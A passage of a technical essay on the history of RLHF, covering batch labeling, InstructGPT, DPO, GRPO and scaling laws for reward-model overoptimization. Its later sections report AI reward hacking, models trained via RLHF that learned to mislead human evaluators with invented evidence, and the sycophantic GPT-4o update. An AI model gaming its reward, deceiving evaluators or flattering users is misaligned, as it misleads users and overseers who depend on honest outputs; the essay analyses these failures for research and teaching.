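The copying result is also based on few runs. Ziegler and colleagues note that results varied considerably between runs and that repeating them with human labelers was expensive. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed to noise. Hugging Face closely reproduced the learning curves for the story tasks, but found summarization training brittle and had difficulty reproducing the copying behavior. One of its summarization runs took almost four days on a machine that costs $31 an hour, for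 a total of close to $3,000, compared with $25 for an Atari run in 2017.

### From online collection to batches

The Pong experiment had led Christiano and colleagues to conclude in 2017 that human feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning". Ziegler and colleagues followed this approach by having their summarization system collect labels during training. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, starting from GPT-2 each time and using all the labels collected so far. By the halfway point, it had requested three quarters of the labels it would collect after the run began. Training paused if the labelers fell behind, whereas the 2017 system had kept training.

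Online collection seems to have helped with summaries. Labelers preferred the model trained with it 64% of the time on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/Daily Mail over a model trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's output. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR.) The model trained without online labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. Overlap with human summaries, measured automatically, was also higher with online collection, but the researchers warn that this gap could be mostly noise.

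The costs were higher than in 2017:

- Labeling, reward learning and policy training ran as one connected system, so a bug in any of them broke everything.
- Researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, because they couldn't work on one part while the others kept changing.
- Answers had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

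The last problem hardly existed when a few contractors compared a few thousand video clips. With 60,000 judgments of text, the researchers came to think that poor data was the main limit on their results, and they say they didn't notice the copying in time because online collection moved so quickly.

They proposed batches as a compromise. People compare a large batch of texts from the original model, the reward model trains on their answers, and the policy then trains against the frozen reward model. People then compare texts from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. This leaves time to check the labels between rounds and lets researchers test each part separately.

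Within a round, the reward model is frozen, like the one the Atari agents exploited in 2018. This is less dangerous for text because the KL penalty, which had no equivalent for the Atari agents, keeps the policy near the texts that people have judged. The next batch can also correct any exploits that appear, though later than online data collection would.

In OpenAI's next project, Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches, trained labelers more carefully, and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. On a subset of two-way choices, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. Because these changes came together, it is impossible to tell from this result how much of the improvement was due to the batches.

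### A minus sign in the wrong place

One night a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced nonsense, and someone would have seen at once that training had failed. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the policy maximized

−r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Training pushed the policy toward the text that people would like least, while still penalizing any departure from natural English. The labelers' instructions for positive stories were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

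The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt a training run that is going wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. The labelers were well placed to notice this problem, since a drop in fluency would not have revealed it. The penalty keeps text natural whether the reward favors the designers' goal or its opposite.

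## 2020 to 2026: which 2017 design choices were kept

Three projects between 2020 and 2022 turned the 2017 method into a standard way of training language models. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization at OpenAI, this time collecting comparisons in batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to carry out customers' requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat assistant trained at Anthropic. Four of the 2017 paper's six authors worked on the 2022 projects: Christiano and Leike on InstructGPT, and Brown and Amodei at Anthropic.

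| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize Reddit posts | Follow written requests of any kind | Hold a helpful and harmless conversation |
| Human judgments | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons |
| What people saw | Two summaries | Four to nine responses | Two responses at each turn |
| Reward model updates | Four versions | A repeatable cycle, but most data came from supervised models | About weekly in the final five weeks |
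| Main result | People preferred a small model's summaries to human ones 61% of the time | People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion | Crowdworkers preferred the model to professional writers about 57% of the time |

### Summaries in batches

Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained these models to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, then used the trained models as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

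Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Each new version of the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. According to the paper's appendix, the first version used about 11,000 comparisons, and later versions used 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000. A little under a quarter of the final set included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The summaries in the other comparisons came from people, supervised models and best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a supervised model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

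The 61% in the table is the preference rate for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A supervised model ten times as large scored 43%. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for only about five percentage points of these models' preference rates.

The labeling took thousands of hours, and training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. An Atari run in 2017 needed about five hours of labeling and one GPU for a day.

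### InstructGPT: ranking several responses at once

InstructGPT's training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Contractors ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the policy on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its responses and no further human labels.

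A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. If there were no ties, the 33,000 rankings would yield between 198,000 and about 1.2 million pairs. But these pairs are far from independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already placed A above C.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the response pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the network had to score each response only once.

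Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This partly addresses the 2019 concern that a model may only have learned its own labelers' quirks, although the new labelers were hired through the same companies.

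### Conversations, with a new model each week

At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn, and continued the conversation from their choice. They picked the better response when testing helpfulness. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful response.

| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
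|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, usually 16, by reward model score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

Picking the more harmful response let crowdworkers explore how badly a model could behave, but it also meant that after the first turn, the conversations rarely showed a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues write that models could learn from this data what not to do, but little about what to do instead. They recommend that others ask crowdworkers to pick the better response in both tasks.

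The weekly updates partly restored the online feedback of 2017, when one policy kept training while its reward changed. Each time, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models, then new policies.

To test whether the fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and another with the same number drawn equally from the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The result supports collecting comparisons from improved models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly RLHF updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. The crowdworkers probably also became more skilled during the project.

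### The choices side by side

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveys training methods for language models before turning to images. The last column below relies mainly on that survey and describes published methods, which may differ from what any particular company uses. The column includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model; verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer; and GRPO, a variant of PPO.

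| Choice | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025–26 publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Pairs of clips, including ties | Best of four texts | Pairs or rankings | Pairs; none for verifiable rewards |
| Unit that gets a reward | Each time step | Whole continuation | Whole response | Usually the whole response |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | Bradley–Terry extended to four options | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, including in DPO |
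| Source of reward | Average of three networks | One network | One network | One network, the policy itself (DPO) or a program |
| Normalization | Mean 0, fixed spread | Mean 0, variance 1 | Demonstrations average 0 (InstructGPT) | Within each group of responses (GRPO) |
| Policy training | A2C or TRPO | PPO | PPO | PPO, GRPO or supervised training (DPO) |
| Starting policy | Random | GPT-2 | Language model, with demonstrations for InstructGPT | Language model trained on demonstrations |
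| Restraint on the policy | Entropy bonus | KL penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty |
| Choice of questions | Largest disagreement | Random samples | No selection by disagreement | Active selection in some research |
| Timing of feedback | Throughout training | Throughout for the main summary models | Batches, some of them weekly | Before policy training in the standard recipe |

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

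All three projects collected more detailed judgments than their reward models used. The loss in the summarization work does not use the labelers' stated confidence. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was, discarded the weakest ones, and gave the rest equal weight. InstructGPT's labelers rated responses from 1 to 7, but Ouyang and colleagues used the ratings for evaluation and trained the reward model on rankings.

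According to Bai and colleagues, the developers of Google's chatbot LaMDA used absolute ratings and supervised learning instead of comparisons. This weakens the case that a good chatbot needs comparisons, though the projects that used reinforcement learning did use them.

For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is now

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)))]

This is the 2017 formula with one score per response instead of a sum over time steps, and without the allowance for 10% random answers. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that the allowance was unnecessary for their data. If people answered at random a fixed share of the time, the reward model's accuracy would level off below 100% however far apart two scores were. In their test, the accuracy of reward models trained only on helpfulness closely followed the plain Bradley–Terry curve, which approaches 100%.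 Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but the formula already predicts frequent disagreement when two scores are close.

Bai and colleagues are less satisfied with using the resulting score as the reward. They say there is "no good reason" to do so apart from simplicity and precedent, and suggest that punishing bad responses more heavily might improve a model's worst behavior. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices, but it doesn't determine how much worse a dangerous answer should count than a dull one.

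### One label, many training examples

A separate reward model still lets a policy train on far more behavior than people could judge. In the summarization work, the policy trained with PPO on a million summaries, about 15 for every human comparison. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. Fifteen summaries per comparison is far fewer than the 9,000 game steps per answer in 2017, but the policy makes dozens of choices in each summary and only one in each game step.

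The reward model can also be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their policy with 175 billion, because this saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Normalization became less critical. Comparisons still don't determine the reward's offset, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A wrong offset could distort the policy in the robot tasks, but it can't for a language model, which receives only one reward per response, regardless of length. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to every total and leaves the best policy unchanged.

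All three projects trained the policy with PPO, a policy gradient method like A2C and TRPO. Stiennon and colleagues improved on the 2019 setup by giving the critic its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. This kept the critic's early errors from damaging the policy's language ability.

### A policy with something to lose

The 2017 agents started with random networks, so anything they learned was a gain. A language model already knows a great deal, and training can make it forget. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT get worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They reduced the losses by adding a third term to the objective:

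average of [reward − KL penalty] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding the term had little effect on how much labelers liked the responses.

Like the Atari agents of 2018, which first imitated an expert's games, InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before comparisons. This gave contractors reasonable responses to rank from the start. Demonstrations aren't essential, however, since Bai and colleagues used none and instead trained their initial model to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations.

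The KL penalty replaced the entropy bonus in all three projects, but its strength varied widely, and including it didn't guarantee that it would hold the policy back. In the summarization work, β was 0.05 and the small model's final divergence was 18 nats, for an average penalty of 0.9. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.9 corresponds to a 71% chance that a person prefers the better response, and a difference of 0.1 to only 52%. Bai and colleagues suspected that their penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

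A weak penalty does little to preserve variety, which the entropy bonus had encouraged in 2017. RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, and comparisons between near-identical responses provide little information for training the reward model. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by putting several versions of the model into the labeling system at once, so the two responses a labeler compared could come from different versions.

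### Ensembles and chosen questions return

The 2017 system averaged three reward models. Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten with different random starting points, but kept only the one that did best on held-out comparisons. Policy training takes less compute this way, since only one large network scores each summary. Bai and colleagues sometimes trained a second reward model on a separate half of the data, but used it to check the policy's progress rather than as part of the reward.

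Ensembles came back in 2023 as a defense against reward hacking. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) cites two studies from that year. According to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is plausible, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share.

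Choosing questions by disagreement also needs several reward models, which is expensive when each is a language model. Ziegler and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that batches suit active selection, since there is time to pick the most useful questions between rounds. Cercola and colleagues found a way to do it with one network. They treat only the weights of its last layer, about 512 numbers, as uncertain. After ordinary training, they measure how fast the loss rises as these weights change. A steep rise means that the data determine a weight closely, while a shallow one means that many values fit almost equally well. The result is a normal distribution over possible weights:

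weights ~ N(θ, H⁻¹)

Here θ is the trained value and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its steepness. The technique is called a Laplace approximation.

The policy generates several responses to a prompt. The program draws one set of weights from the distribution and selects the response that those weights score highest. It then chooses a second response for comparison by combining two criteria, a high predicted score and high uncertainty about which response will be preferred. The uncertainty criterion is close to the 2017 idea. The table shows how often the resulting reward model predicted the preferred response on new prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

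| How the program chose the rival | 1,400 comparisons, three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Uncertainty only | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| High score only | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every selection method beat choosing pairs at random, but with more data, comparing strong responses gave the best results, rather than seeking uncertainty. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that comparisons between better responses are more useful. It gives weaker support to the 2017 rule of asking for comparisons where the reward models disagree.

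The evidence is also preliminary. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model answered the questions in place of people. Random selection did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that single runs are noisy. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, so it isn't known whether a policy trained on it would write better responses. They didn't compare their method with an ensemble either.

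### Direct preference optimization

DPO, introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which the GPT-2 work had already used. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward of a response y to a prompt x through the policy π and the fixed reference model ρ:

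r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to calculate because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For responses A and B, the difference is

D = β log[π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)]

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. If a person preferred A, the loss is

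loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−D))]

Every quantity in D is a probability that a language model can compute directly. The policy's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores, and ordinary supervised training can adjust them.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so D is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, D becomes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A rises from 0.5 to only 0.535. To reach 0.731, the probability of A relative to B would have to grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. A small β therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

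The formula also has a weakness, because D depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of A falls to half its original value and that of B falls to a quarter, D still rises and the loss still improves, although the policy has become less likely to write the response people preferred. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

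DPO also gives up the main way the 2017 method reduced human labeling. A separate reward model can score any number of new responses, while basic DPO learns only from pairs that someone has already labeled. Researchers can still score new responses with the reward that the trained policy and the reference model together define, or collect new comparisons and train again. If they do neither, the policy learns from a fixed set of behavior, as the Pong agents did when all their labels came from the beginning of training.

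### Comparisons by AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the reward model but replaced human comparisons with AI-written ones for harmlessness, while still using human comparisons for helpfulness. To compare two responses for harmlessness, a language model judges which better follows a written principle. A reward model then learns from these judgments as it would from human ones. People still decide what counts as harmless, but they do so by writing principles instead of labeling thousands of conversations.

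An AI judge resembles the program that supplied synthetic labels in 2017, but it has no access to a true reward and can misjudge a response, possibly in the same way every time.

In some tasks, however, a reward model can be more reliable than the individual people who labeled its training data, because it averages over their inconsistent answers. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 of their comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers. Averaging can't correct a preference that most labelers share, though.

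AI judges also remove one obstacle to continuous online labeling, the need for quick answers from people. A language model answers in seconds, so it can judge the policy's latest responses throughout training, as it did in the experiment by Cercola and colleagues. Whether its judgments are as good as a person's depends on the task. In the jumping-humanoid trial, for example, most volunteers preferred the jump learned from human choices.

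### Verifiable rewards for mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, people often don't need to judge which response is better, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives a response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This method returns to the kind of reward that Atari games provided and that Christiano and colleagues had hidden from their agents.

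According to Wu and colleagues, most such systems train the policy with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty but drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm applies a response's advantage to every token in it. Removing the critic cuts memory and computing roughly in half, by the survey's estimate. The rescaling resembles the 2017 normalization but is done separately for each prompt.

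If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The 2017 agents had the same difficulty in Enduro, where human labelers helped by rewarding progress toward passing a car. A checker that scores only the final answer can't reward partial progress, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which pretraining and demonstrations provide.

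A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but only to the extent that the check captures the goal. Code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues also use the term loosely. One of their examples is a threshold on the score from CLIP, a neural network that rates how well an image matches a caption. The threshold is fixed, but CLIP is itself a learned model and can score images wrongly.

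The 2017 method was designed for tasks for which nobody could write a reward function, and verifiable rewards don't cover those tasks. No test can determine whether a summary conveys the point of a post or whether a refusal is tactful. Wu and colleagues describe the three steps of InstructGPT as the basis of most modern RLHF for such goals. They also list reward models trained on people's choices between images, which developers use to make image generators produce more attractive pictures.

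It is harder to determine how much human comparison data goes into the leading commercial models of 2026. A survey of published methods shows which techniques exist, but not how a company combines them or how many of its labels come from people. OpenAI and Anthropic published label counts and reward-model sizes in 2022, but those figures describe models that are four years old.

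## 2020 to 2026: the same failures in language models

Language models trained on human feedback have failed in the same three ways as the Atari and robot agents of 2017 and 2018. Policies have produced outputs unlike the data on which the reward model was accurate, human judges have mistaken bad answers for good ones, and judges have rewarded qualities that the designers didn't want. Researchers have measured the first failure most carefully, because they can study it with a program in place of human judges.

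### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tested how much they could optimize a policy against a frozen reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their summarization reward model, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved slightly away from the supervised model wrote better summaries. With more optimization, quality fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher predicted rewards were worse.

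One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 nats for the small model in the main results. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Several of its other summaries also describe someone as stubborn, mention a rejected "reasonable compromise offer" and end with "pls halp". They still convey roughly what each post was about.

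Tests of the final reward models suggest where such habits come from. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added the pointless question "What should I do?" The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question 66% of the time, and the larger one 25% of the time. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, so a closing question was probably a sign of a good summary there. A policy trained heavily to raise its score would then learn to add a plea for help to every summary.

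Rewards that aren't learned can have this weakness too. When Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

### A formula for the peak

Mapping the whole curve with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, much as Christiano and colleagues had used the hidden score of an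 Atari game.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling

α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and the original policy scores 0. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for best-of-N. The table applies the reinforcement learning formula to the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

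| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

With these values, training against the reward model improves the policy most if it stops at a KL divergence of 20. At 148, the policy has lost the whole gain, and beyond that it is worse than the model it started from.

The best-of-N formula is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they ran N up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

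Two kinds of error produce the curve. Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally. Then only half of any gain in the score is real. The policy improves less than its score does, but under the simple assumptions Gao and colleagues use, this error can't make the policy worse than before. They attribute the curve's fall mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs on text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the length at which people stop preferring them.

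This mechanism caused the endless Pong rally and the failures of the frozen Atari reward models. The language experiments also measured how far a policy can be optimized before this happens.

Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and repeating the same data four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from the reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

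Their result on the KL penalty is more of a problem for the standard method. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it. The penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

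### What later work has revised

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not prevent the decline in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

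Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help, as it did for Atari agents. Gao and colleagues calculated how much, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. In the example above, a policy that travels a distance of 8 with one reward model scores 1.35. With four reward models in turn, each used for a distance of 2, it scores 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tried this with four rounds of training, again with a large reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The 2017 system had kept only the last 3,000 comparisons, but in these experiments, training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using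 only the latest ones.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a policy carried over between rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting from the supervised model each round was more reliable. The calculation by Gao and colleagues omits this risk because it treats each stretch of training as a fresh start. Wolf and colleagues used small networks, with 410 million parameters in the policy, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

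Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. If the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve, the best of 2M responses exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, a gain of 40% for 500 times the data. A KL divergence much larger than log M adds risk without adding any achievable gain, so the formula also indicates how far to let the policy move.

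In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak score followed this rule closely and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. The two fit about equally well for the smallest reward model, but √log M fit significantly better for the two larger ones. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so their rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

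A more accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges' preferences were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

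In one setting, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 from the gold judge, then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Their gold judge had also learned from Reddit votes, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

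The setup in these experiments partly resembles the online feedback of 2017, because the policy wrote new stories throughout training and the judge compared them immediately. But the judge never changed, so, like a frozen reward model, it would keep approving any exploit it failed to recognize.

### Wrong answers that people approve

A gold reward model can't show whether human evaluators are mistaken. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing OpenAI's grasping robot as an example. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for such mistakes with real evaluators on two tasks where the correct answer was known.

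In the first task, question answering, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model built from evaluations of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

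They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
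|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

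Both models made up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model did so more convincingly. In one example it added made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The original model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The trained model's arguments were more consistent.

### How realistic was the training?

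Researchers who later tried to build on this work found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the policy. The reward models scored answers and arguments without access to the passage. In most cases, the policy's input therefore lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. When these researchers repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

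They then gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text had a large effect, but the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

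Members of the original team replied that common training software also shortens long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a judge with no time to check it. They stand by their claim of unintended deception but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. The argument about hurried judges is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the passage. The paper mentions neither restriction, although it presents the training as a standard form of RLHF.

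The human results still show that a language model can become better at persuading people without becoming more accurate, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is more reliable because nobody has shown that it disappears under better conditions, though the software also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The people fooled by the grasping robot were also supplying the labels, so their mistake became part of the reward. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators gave their judgments only after training, so these did not feed into the reward, although the researchers had modeled the programming reward on how evaluators tended to check programs. A policy that learned to satisfy a reward model with too little information also satisfied hurried people. In both cases, the underlying problem is that a judge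 rewards what looks right and lacks the means to check it.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the closest equivalent of what happened when labelers taught Atari agents to hit the ball instead of scoring. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others as evidence that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic and that people approve flawed answers when they are sycophantic. They point out, however, that the part of the study with human judges used a prompt telling the model to deceive the judges. That part shows that people can fall for such answers, but not that models trained in the normal way write equally persuasive ones.

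The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

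OpenAI attributed much of the change to a new source of reward, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose, for example, that the policy maximizes a weighted average of the two.

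| Response | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Average with 30% weight on thumbs | Average with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

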